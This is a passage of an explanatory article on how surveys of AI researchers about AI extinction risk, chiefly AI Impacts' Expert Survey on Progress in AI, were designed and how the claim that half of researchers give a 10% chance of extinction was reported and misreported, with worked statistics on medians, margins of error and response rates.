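# How surveys of AI researchers are reported and misreported

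## How were AI researchers surveyed, and what were they asked?

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask people who work on AI to guess when machines will match human abilities and how well or badly that will turn out. Various groups have run such surveys since at least 2009. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most people who have heard of it know it for the claim that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Whether such a claim is a fair report depends on who answered, exactly what they were asked, and which statistic the writer chose.

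### The four rounds

AI experts aren't licensed, so AI Impacts uses a mechanical rule to choose whom to survey: it invites people who have recently published at leading research venues. Most research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, is published at conferences rather than in journals. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts contacted authors at two of these conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer complaints about the method, says AAAI and IJCAI are slightly less prestigious than the others and cover a wider range of AI topics.

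The 2016 survey had 352 respondents. The 2022 survey, which ran from 12 June to 3 August, had 738. It went to a random half of the people who had published at the two conferences in 2021, because the team was sharing its list of email addresses with another survey.

In 2023 the number of respondents jumped to 2,778. The results first appeared in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2025 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title, which also covers the 2022 round and describes the recruiting in detail. They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After an announcement in early October 2023, they tested the effect of payment by offering 5% of the addresses $50 (or the same sum for a charity) for completing the survey and inviting another 5% without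 a reward. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those first invited without it. Most invitations went out on 15 October, four reminders followed, and the survey closed on 24 October.

Grace recalls that in 2022 the various versions of the invitation drew responses from 8 or 9% of recipients, and that the response rate rose to about 17% after the team sent several reminders.

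The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This was to guard against non-response bias, the error that arises when people who take part hold different views from those who do not. Of the 20,066 email addresses, 1,607 did not work. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15%, based on 2,778 respondents out of the 18,459 people its emails could have reached. It does not count another 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Of the respondents, 95% finished the survey. In 2022 the response rate was 17%, but only 73% of respondents finished.

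Grace and colleagues checked whether tripling the number of venues had brought in a different sort of researcher. They found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page on the group's wiki, almost every question in the 2023 round was identical to its predecessor in 2016 and 2022.

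The fourth round took much longer to publish. At the end of October 2025, at least ten months after the team had collected the answers, Grace still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By AI Impacts' own figures, the 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents than the 2024 round, so it is wrong to call the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

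### The questions about catastrophe

The oldest of these, called the outcome question from here on, dates from 2016 and is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts says that the world has reached HLMI once machines working without human help can do any task better than people and at lower cost. Such machines only have to be feasible, even if nobody adopts them. Other parts of the survey cover when HLMI might arrive. The outcome question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist one day, then asks how good or bad they think its overall effect on humanity will be "in the long run".

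Respondents divide 100% among five kinds of impact. A fairly hopeful respondent might put 20% on "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", 35% on "on balance good", 25% on "more or less neutral", 15% on "on balance bad" and 5% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the category whose figure gets quoted.

Two details of the wording are easy to leave out when describing the question. A researcher who thinks HLMI will never come still has to answer as if it will. Extinction is also only an example of an extremely bad result, so a respondent who mostly fears, say, a permanent worldwide dictatorship could count that in the same category.

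Grace (2022), who designed the survey, wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the levels of badness in the question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she had added two questions that explicitly mention extinction. A third followed in 2023. All three begin with "What probability do you put on", then name a cause, then give the result as "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One of them ends with a time limit.

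| Short name | Cause | Time limit | First asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction question | "future AI advances" | none | 2022 |
| Loss-of-control question | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 2022 |
| Hundred-year question | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 2023 |

None of the three questions is conditional on HLMI existing, so people who doubt that it will exist can give a lower answer for that reason. The questions also include disempowerment, because Grace wanted to count futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people are still alive. She concedes in the FAQ that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a given answer refers to everyone being dead. As some evidence that the share is small, she mentions that some respondents brought up dangers other than extinction in their written comments.

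Other studies have borrowed the survey's wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reuses the general extinction question word for word, but with AI models as respondents instead of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts the question for the audience of a talk at Harvard.

### One respondent's path

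AI Impacts keeps its survey short through random allocation. The software shows each question, or each variant of a question, to a randomly chosen subset of respondents, so nobody answers the whole survey.

Respondents to the 2023 survey did not all get the same questions. Half, chosen at random, were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) for every question about timing and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the probabilities. Respondents were also randomly assigned a question about either when HLMI will be feasible or when labour will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. About half of the respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, including AI-made misinformation and worsening inequality. Everyone was asked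 the outcome question, which included the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome. The survey also covered 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, but each respondent was asked about only four.

The random assignment that matters most for the extinction figures happens near the end of the survey. Half of the respondents get the general extinction question, a quarter get the loss-of-control question and a quarter get the hundred-year question. Our researcher gets the hundred-year question, answers 2%, fills in some details about herself and finishes. She never saw the other two versions, so her missing answers to them don't reflect her opinions or her patience.

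The actual counts follow the same pattern. In 2023, 2,704 people answered the outcome question, 1,321 the general extinction question, 661 the loss-of-control question and 655 the hundred-year question. The last three numbers add up to 2,637, or 95% of all respondents. On average, 96% of the people shown an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped one.

Questions are assigned at random, so the 655 people who answered the hundred-year question should resemble all 2,778 respondents. They may not resemble AI researchers in general, because random assignment doesn't correct for who agreed to take the survey. Dividing respondents into smaller groups makes the results less precise. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general extinction question and 162 the loss-of-control question, compared with 559 for the outcome question. Comparisons between variants of a question also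 compare different groups of people.

### Median, mean and share

Suppose seven researchers answer the general extinction question as follows:

0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60%

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Here it is the fourth answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, or 98 divided by 7, which is 14%. The share at or above 10% is the proportion of people who answered 10% or higher. Three of the seven did, or 43%.

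All of these correctly describe the same seven answers. The 43% is the most likely to mislead, because it is a share of people but looks like a probability of disaster. In this group, 43% of researchers said the chance is at least 10%, so it would be false to report that "researchers say the chance is 43%", an answer none of the seven gave.

The three figures also depend on different answers. If the most worried person's answer rises from 60% to 95%, the mean rises from 14% to 19%, while the median and the share stay the same. If the middle person's answer rises from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the share rises to 57%, but the mean rises by less than one point. The phrase "or higher" also matters, because one person in the original group answered exactly 10%, and the share *above* 10% is only 29%. People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, so in a real survey many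 answers can fall exactly on a threshold like this.

The real answers were spread out much like the invented ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question in 2023. For the outcome question in the same year, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

### The medians so far

These are the medians for each question in the first three rounds. For the outcome question, the figure is the probability respondents assigned to "extremely bad".

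| Survey | Outcome question | General extinction question | Loss-of-control question | Hundred-year question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 5% | 5% | 10% | not asked |
| 2023 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The 10% for loss of control looks strange, because extinction from AI advances of any kind must be at least as likely as extinction from losing control of AI, which is one way AI advances could cause it. Grace noticed this as soon as the 2022 answers were in and called the result "weirdly more". Different people had answered the two questions, so no individual had contradicted themselves, and she suggested that the middle of the distribution was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%.

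The 2023 figures fit that explanation rather well. Of the people who got the general extinction question, 47% gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who got the loss-of-control question. Because the share goes from just under half to just over half, the median moves from 5% to 10%, so the doubling in the table reflects quite a small difference in opinion. Chance could produce a four-point gap between groups of this size. So could a framing effect, in which answers change because of a question's wording rather than its substance. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes disaster easier to picture.

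The column of 5% medians for the outcome question can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that nothing changed in seven years. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

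## Do half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of extinction?

A 2022 survey by AI Impacts supports only a narrower claim than the one people usually repeat. In it, 162 researchers estimated the chance that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". At least half of them gave 10% or more. Another 149 researchers answered a broader question, about AI advances of any kind causing the same result, and fewer than half of them gave 10% or more. Most people who quote the 10% figure leave out that it comes from the question about losing control, that it covers disempowerment as well as extinction, or both.

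### Three possible sources

The claim goes back to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a results page the group published on 3 August 2022. The team contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some of them partial. The response counts and means for the two extinction questions come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| 2022 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at or above 10% |
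|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| General extinction question | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | less than half |
| Loss-of-control question | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least half |

AI Impacts' results page gives the exact share of respondents who answered 10% or more only for the outcome question, but the medians show whether that share reached half on the other two. The general extinction question had 149 answers, so the median is the 75th from lowest to highest. It was 5%, so at least 75 people answered 5% or less and at most 74 answered 10% or more. The other question had 162 answers and a median of 10%. That median is halfway between the 81st and 82nd answers, so the 82nd must be at least 10%. At least 81 people, or half of those who answered, therefore gave 10% or more.

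Each of the three questions supports a different claim. Half of the respondents who were asked the loss-of-control question gave at least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is the only one of the three questions for which "half" and "10%" are both strictly correct. Because 10% was the median answer, it is equally correct to write that half gave 10% *or less*, but I know of no headline worded that way.

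The outcome question supports saying "nearly half", as Grace (2023) does in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* Rounding 48% up to half does little harm. Replacing "extremely bad" with "extinction" changes the meaning more, though it is not unreasonable. Grace notes that the questions that mention extinction explicitly had medians of 5% and 10%, no lower than the outcome question's 5%. She guesses that much of the probability people put on "extremely bad" refers to disasters on the scale of extinction. But the explicit questions also cover disempowerment, so their medians are not for extinction alone.

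The general extinction question is the closest match for a writer who wants to say that AI might cause extinction, without naming a cause. Half of respondents to that question gave at least a 5% chance, so the supportable figure is 5%, not 10%. In its 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts makes only this weaker claim about the typical researcher, on the grounds that it holds for every version of the question.

Researchers did not agree on 5% or 10%. A quarter of those who answered the outcome question put the chance of an extremely bad result at 0%, while Grace reports that 9% of people put it at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016. Answers to the loss-of-control question varied even more. The middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points, so the most worried quarter must have given about 30% or more.

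### Why did the narrower question get the higher answer?

Grace at first suspected chance differences between the randomly assigned groups. AI Impacts also mentions the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. For example, a flood in California caused by an earthquake can seem more likely than a flood anywhere in North America from any cause, because the first is easier to imagine. Similarly, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives readers a specific story to imagine, which "future AI advances" does not.

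A small shift in opinion can double the medians, so the means are a better guide to whether the results differed because of chance or the questions' wording. In 2022 the mean for the loss-of-control question was 4.8 points higher than for the general extinction question. The margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points, because the groups were small and the answers varied widely, so chance could just about explain it.

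Chance can't easily explain the difference in 2023. AI Impacts had many more answers that year, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports means of 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances in general. The gap had shrunk to 3.2 points, but the margin of error had shrunk to about 2.3. Together with the difference in the same direction the year before, this suggests that the loss-of-control wording raises answers by about three points on average, much less than the doubled median suggests.

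Vividness may not be the only reason, because a respondent in a hurry could misread the loss-of-control question as "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction to follow?", which should get higher answers.

When AI Impacts asked 149 people how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similar, fewer than half gave a chance of 10% or more. These people were picked at random from the same pool as the 162 who were asked about extinction through loss of control, at least 81 of whom gave 10% or more. Anyone who gives that answer should, to be consistent, give at least 10% to extinction from AI, which is an argument for leaving out the cause when reporting the result. But the direct answers are a better guide to what researchers say about extinction from AI, though they may be a worse guide to what researchers would say after thinking about both questions together.

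### How much could chance move these figures?

Even if everything else about a survey is perfect, a different random draw of people would have given slightly different results. For a share of people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of answers. For the loss-of-control question, p is about 0.5 and n is 162. Dividing 0.25 by 162 and taking the square root gives 0.039, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points.

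| 2022 question | Answers | Margin of error on a share near half |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | 559 | ± 4.1 points |
| General extinction question | 149 | ± 8.0 points |
| Loss-of-control question | 162 | ± 7.7 points |

For the outcome question, this puts the true share of researchers who would give at least a 10% chance between 44% and 52%. That range includes half, so the difference between 48% and 50% matters little.

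The results for the extinction questions are less certain. Suppose exactly half of all the researchers in the pool would give 10% or more to the general extinction question. In a random group of 149, the share would usually be between 42% and 58%. If it were 49%, the median would be below 10%, probably at 5%, and if it were 51%, the median would be 10% or more. In the 2022 data, fewer than half of the people who answered the general extinction question gave at least 10%, but the data can't establish that this holds for the whole pool. They also can't establish that more than half of the pool would give at least 10% to the loss-of-control question.

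The loss-of-control result held up well in 2023, when 51% of 661 respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, with a margin of error of just under four points. "About half" was a fair description in 2022 and was better supported a year later.

These margins cover only random sampling error, not non-response bias. Some critics reported a "4% response rate" after dividing the number of answers to the extinction question by the number of invitations. That calculation counts people who never saw the question as having refused to answer it.

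### How the sentence changed

The claim was going around by the end of 2022, according to *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), an article attacking it. The claim became famous in the spring of 2023, largely because of Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns about the harms of social media and AI. Many people knew them from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

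Harris and Raskin gave the figure within minutes in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk to an invited audience. It appeared in an opening video. They then introduced it from the stage as a number that had come as a surprise, and repeated it for emphasis: "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI".

This sentence is closer to the data than its reputation suggests. Harris and Raskin included the cause, so their claim still referred to the question with a median answer of 10%. But they left out disempowerment, so a listener would think all the probabilities were for extinction alone. They also described the respondents as "AI researchers" in general. And they mentioned neither the survey nor the 162 people who answered the question, which made the number hard for anyone in the room to look up.

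The podcast version came out on 24 March 2023. The episode's page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the claim as the first of the "major takeaways". It again gives loss of control as the cause and cites no survey.

On the same day, the *New York Times* ran *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023). It improved the claim by dating the survey to 2022, writing "half of those surveyed" instead of half of AI researchers, and keeping "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in brackets. But it said the danger came "from future A.I. systems" and did not mention control. That is close to the wording of the general extinction question, which had a median of 5%. The essay therefore combines the number from one question with the description of another.

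The essay's description of the respondents is worse. Harari and colleagues write that the survey went to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". But AI Impacts chose people by where they had published, not by employer. Some respondents surely worked at leading AI companies, but the survey wasn't a poll of those companies' researchers.

"Over 700" is right for the survey as a whole, which had 738 participants, but only 162 of them answered the loss-of-control question. Half of that group is about 81 people, while a reader who sees "over 700" will infer that about 350 gave a 10% chance of catastrophe. The 162 are a fair sample of the 738, but the margin of error is nearly eight points, about twice what a reader would expect if 700 people had answered.

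Other writers repeated the essay's version within weeks. Lohre's *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future* copied the opening onto a Cincinnati website. In South Africa, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) shortened the description to "700 AI academics and researchers", which was more accurate because it left out the companies.

A month after the essay, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped to organise an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, repeated the claim in *Time*. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) wrote that "half of AI researchers" put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% or more. Later in the article he wrote "half of *all* AI researchers". He linked both sentences to the AI Impacts results page, so unlike the others he gave readers an easy way to check. The page reported that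 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the question closest to what he had written. Futurism then quoted his first sentence unchanged.

| Who | Cause | Disempowerment included? | Whose opinion | Could a reader find the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin | inability to control AI | no | "AI researchers" | no |
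| Center for Humane Technology | inability to control AI | no | "AI researchers" | no |
| Harari and colleagues | future AI systems | yes | half of "over 700" | year given, no name |
| Tegmark | AI | no | "AI researchers", then "all" of them | yes, by a link |

In none of these sentences did the writers say how many people had answered the question.

AI Impacts shares some of the blame for the loss of "disempowerment". When Grace announced the results in August 2022, she used "x-risk", short for existential risk, and "human extinction" in the same sentence and put the full wording in footnotes. A commenter on the post complained that these were two names for the same thing, and that using both made the odd pair of medians look less odd, because existential risk is usually the broader category. AI Impacts' results page also puts the general extinction question under the heading "Extinction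 from AI". By October 2025 Grace had become more careful. AI Impacts warns in its FAQ that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

Some versions of the claim left out the 10%. BroBible's headline was *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. If "could" means only that the chance isn't zero, half is too low, since three quarters of respondents to the outcome question gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 0% chance. But half is far too high if readers take the headline to mean that researchers expect extinction, since only 9% put that chance at 50% or more.

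Opponents of the claim have simplified it too. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* states it accurately enough in its title, but then sums it up as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us". Hardly anybody in the survey believed that, and Harris, Raskin and Tegmark had not said that half did.

### The aeroplane

Most people who remember the claim remember it through an analogy with a plane. In the talk, Harris and Raskin asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who make it said there was a 10% chance it would crash with everyone on board. Harari and colleagues opened their essay with the same analogy and added that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on that plane. Tegmark instead used the analogy of an asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of wiping us out.

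The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the comparison "wildly misleading" the day after the essay came out. Engineers who estimate the safety of a flight rely on well-understood physics, mechanics and data, Giansiracusa (2023) wrote, while the estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers" with nothing meaningful behind them.

He has a point about where the numbers come from. AI Impacts told respondents to its 2022 questionnaire that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked them to "just give us your current best guesses". The questionnaire was expected to take about 15 minutes. A researcher who answers 10% may only mean that the danger seems real and not very likely, whereas an engineer who says that a plane has a 10% chance of crashing has presumably found something wrong with it, such as a crack in the wing.

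Even people who are worried about AI describe their estimates this way. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in 2011 that the chance of a very bad result might be 5% or might be 50%, and "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this". Jan Leike, who has led safety teams at two AI companies, accepted a range of more than 10% and less than 90%. No airline would accept either answer as a safety assessment. The asteroid is an even worse comparison, because astronomers calculate its path from measurements of its position. They wouldn't split into a quarter who were sure it would miss and a tenth who thought it would probably hit.

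The aeroplane comparison also leaves out what the other engineers think. Suppose the plane had 100 engineers, and they answered as researchers answered the outcome question in 2022. Then 25 would say there is no chance of a crash, 27 would give a chance above zero but below 10%, 39 would give at least 10% but less than 50%, and 9 would give 50% or more. I'm not sure this fuller picture is more reassuring. If you didn't know which engineers to trust and averaged their answers, you would get 14%. The 9 most worried engineers contribute at least 4.5 of those 14 points, so a passenger who dismissed them would get a considerably lower average, but the risk would still be higher than anyone tolerates in an airliner.

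Other differences matter more for the decision itself. A passenger who refuses to board loses a holiday, but forgoing advanced AI may mean giving up a lot more, since the same researchers who worried about disaster put, on average, a 50% chance on it turning out good or extremely good for humanity. The extinction questions that AI Impacts used in 2022 also had no time limit, whereas the risk of a plane crash applies to a single flight. And most of the respondents were people who had published machine learning research in 2021, so surveying them is more like asking a large number of aeronautics researchers about a type of aircraft that doesn't exist yet than asking a plane's own engineers whether it will crash.

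In defence of the aeroplane comparison, a passenger doesn't need an accurate number, because boarding would be a mistake whether the true risk was 10%, 5% or 2%. The mix-up between the general extinction question and the loss-of-control question therefore matters very little for the comparison, though it matters a great deal for the accuracy of the claim. Few people would change their minds about boarding if the figure were the 5% that half of the general group gave. To answer the comparison on its own terms, a critic would have to argue that the researchers are wrong by a factor of thousands. If the numbers mean nothing, as Giansiracusa believes, the researchers could be that far off, but the risk could equally be higher than they think.

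Engineers' rough guesses about danger have also been worth hearing in at least one real case. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, Feynman (1986) reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the high figures coming from working engineers and the low ones from management. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttles had flown 135 missions by the time they retired in 2011, and two of those had killed their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is roughly what the engineers had estimated.

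This supports the comparison only partly, because Shuttle engineers had tested the parts, watched earlier flights and knew which components were wearing out, while AI researchers have no previous extinctions to learn from. AI Impacts itself describes the forecasts as rough estimates and not very reliable. It defends them on the grounds that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway, and that people had often assumed nobody in AI was worried. The survey is quite strong evidence against that assumption. It matters that so many researchers are worried, even if their odds are wrong, and a sensible response would be to investigate the risk properly.

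The comparison with a plane also fails because telling passengers that a plane is likely to crash doesn't fix it, while warnings about AI are meant to change the odds. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that a single probability hides what a person expects society to do. One researcher may give a high number because she thinks a disaster is almost impossible to prevent, and another because he thinks people could prevent it but won't bother.

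### The claim in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent example of campaigners using the 2022 survey is on the same website. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, argue that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like current methods. If Anyone Builds It reports at the top of its expert opinions page that 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome.

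This is more careful than anything from the spring of 2023. It gives the exact share instead of "half", uses the survey's wording for the outcome, and doesn't present the question as being only about extinction. But it describes the sample as "738 attendees" of NeurIPS and ICML. They had published papers there, which doesn't mean they attended, and 559 of them answered this question. It also omits the condition that HLMI will exist.

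The bigger problem is that the figure was out of date. AI Impacts had published the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024, well over a year before the book came out. This time 2,704 people answered the outcome question, and the share at or above 10% had fallen from 48% to 38%. With that many answers the margin of error is less than two points, so the fall is much too big to be luck. In 2025 the site still gave the older, more alarming figure from the smaller survey. It stated that survey's year but didn't mention the newer one.

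A campaigner could have updated the cruder claim from *The AI Dilemma* with 2023 data and still said "half", as long as the claim was about loss of control and included disempowerment. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, and it was highest for loss of control. That figure was also based on four times as many answers as the earlier one.

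Tegmark's essay in *Time* also still says "half of AI researchers" and "half of all AI researchers", with links to the 2022 results. *Time* last modified the page in August 2026.

Some of the debate has moved from surveys to individuals' estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) covered a dispute over a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios showed that he was hardly the first to give such an estimate by citing the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk (as high as 20%). Hubinger's estimate is a much stronger claim than the old survey's 10% figure, because it covers only extinction and only the next ten years.

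Estimates like these have the advantage of being attributed to named people, but they are also easy to cherry-pick. Axios gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, while the If Anyone Builds It page quotes him as saying "more than 50 percent" in a 2024 interview. AI Impacts at least had a rule for whom to ask, and it counted the quarter who answered 0%.

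## Did only 4% of researchers answer the question?

No, AI Impacts invited about 4,271 researchers to its 2022 survey, and 738 of them (17%) took part. The 4% counts only the people who answered one question, which most of the 738 never saw. But nobody knows for certain what the 83% who didn't respond think.

### Where the 4% comes from

The best-known version of this rebuttal is *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, published on 9 May 2023 by the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin. Sundin treats the claim as a factoid, meaning something invented or assumed but presented as fact. He pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question about losing control of AI, and 162 out of 4,271 is 4%. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article the next day. Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, also fact-checked the claim that spring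 and found the survey unconvincing.

Sundin's division gives 3.8%, which is the product of two rates: 17.3% of the researchers invited responded to the survey, and 22% of those respondents (162 of 738) answered the loss-of-control question. Only the 17.3% measures how many people accepted the invitation. The 22% is low mainly because AI Impacts showed the question to a random subset of respondents. The others got the general extinction question or neither. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, more than 90% of the people who saw any given question in the 2023 survey answered it. If the same was true in 2022, at most about 180 people saw the loss-of-control question, and 162 of them answered.

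The same division gives odd results for the 2023 survey, when AI Impacts' emails reached 18,459 people.

| 2023 question | Answers | Answers divided by 18,459 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | 2,704 | 15% |
| General extinction question | 1,321 | 7% |
| Loss-of-control question | 661 | 4% |
| Hundred-year question | 655 | 4% |
| When will AI be able to fold laundry? | about 250 | 1% |

AI Impacts divided 39 tasks among the researchers, so a low number of answers about one task, such as laundry, doesn't show that researchers were especially reluctant to discuss it.

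Sundin could fairly have complained that writers were making a claim about a whole profession from only 162 answers. But a small random sample makes an estimate less precise without biasing it towards or away from worry.

Readers in 2023 could have found out that participants received random subsets of the questions. Grace mentioned the random allocation in her original announcement, and AI Impacts explains it on its results page. But she now concedes that the announcement was terse, and thinks this may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

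### The 179 people who left early

Random allocation doesn't explain all the missing answers in 2022. Every respondent was due to get the outcome question, but 559 of the 738 answered it. In 2023 respondents couldn't continue without answering this question. If the same was true in 2022, the other 179 must have left the survey at or before it. The results page describes some of the 738 responses as partial, and 536 people finished the survey, which is consistent with this.

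Most of the people who dropped out did so before answering the outcome question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 711 people answered at least one question about timing, so at least 152 people answered a timing question but not the outcome question. Only 23 fewer people finished the survey than answered the outcome question.

People may have left because each timing question asks for three estimates, which is tedious. Or they may have seen "human extinction" given as an example, decided the survey was silly, and closed it. The counts fit both explanations. The second would be a problem for the 48% figure, because the people who stayed would be more worried than those who left.

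The 179 people who left could have biased the result only by a limited amount. About 268 of the 559 people who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If everyone who left would have given a lower chance, the share among all 738 people who started would be 36%. If they all would have given at least 10%, it would be 61%.

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that dropouts did not bias the results, but its evidence comes from 2023, when 95% of respondents reached the end. Grace calculated that the 2023 median would still be 5% in the worst case, where the 5% who left were the least worried people and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question. In 2022, 179 people left. If they were the least worried people in the survey, the true median for the outcome question would be the answer about a third of the way up the list of recorded answers, ranked from lowest to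 highest. That answer would be above zero, because only a quarter of people answered 0%, but it could easily be below 5%.

Dropouts may also explain some of the fall from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If most of the people who quit the 2022 survey were unworried, the share among everyone who started it was already near 38%, and part of the fall came from more people finishing the survey in 2023. The fall may therefore be weaker evidence of good news than it appears.

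### The people who never started

The much larger gap is the 83% of invited researchers who didn't take part. A simple formula shows how much they could matter:

share among everyone invited = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Here r is the response rate, p is the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, and q is the share of non-respondents who would have done so. For the outcome question in 2022, r is 17% and p is 48%. Nobody knows q. If it is zero, the share among everyone invited is 8%. If it is 100%, the share is 91%. (This assumes that the 559 people who answered the question can stand in for all 738 respondents. Counting the leavers as unknown too, the range is 6% to 93%.)

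A bigger survey doesn't narrow this range. In 2023 AI Impacts had nearly four times as many respondents, but with a response rate of 15% and a share of 38%, the bounds are 6% and 91%. The width of the range equals the proportion of people who didn't respond. So the survey can't prove a claim about "half of AI researchers" without assuming that the people who responded are similar to the people who didn't.

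The extremes are also very unlikely. For the true share in 2022 to be 8%, every worried researcher on the list would have had to respond, which doesn't happen in surveys of busy people. It is more useful to ask how much more likely to respond the worried researchers would need to have been than the others. The table works this out backwards from the 48%.

| Worried researchers' chance of responding, compared with everyone else's | Share of everyone invited who would give at least 10% |
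|---|---|
| the same | 48% |
| 1.5 times as high | 38% |
| twice as high | 32% |
| three times as high | 24% |
| about ten times as high (all of them responded) | 8% |

Ordinary differences in willingness to respond could therefore mean that the true share is a third rather than half, but only an extraordinary difference could reduce it to a small fringe. The bias could also go the other way. If unworried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as worried ones, the true share would be 58%.

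### Is 17% low?

AI Impacts defends its response rate by citing a white paper that Hamilton published in 2003 for a company that ran online surveys. Hamilton analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%. Surveys with longer invitation lists tended to get lower rates, and Hamilton expected a rate of around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

By that standard, the 15% response rate in 2023 is good, since the list had 20,066 addresses. The 17% that AI Impacts got in 2022 is less impressive, because that list was about a fifth as long. It is well below Hamilton's median, though scientists also tend to respond less than other groups. A 2025 University College London survey of AI researchers did worse, and its response rate really was 4%.

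A normal response rate isn't much of a defence anyway, because plenty of normal surveys are biased. Cook, Heath and Thompson rightly argue in *A Meta-Analysis of Response Rates in Web- or Internet-Based Surveys* that the response rate matters only if it affects how representative the respondents are. They also found that web surveys got higher response rates when researchers contacted people more often, addressed them personally and wrote to them in advance. AI Impacts did all three in 2023 and also paid people. This probably brought in some researchers who had no particular interest in the subject, which is more valuable than the extra responses.

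### Who stayed away?

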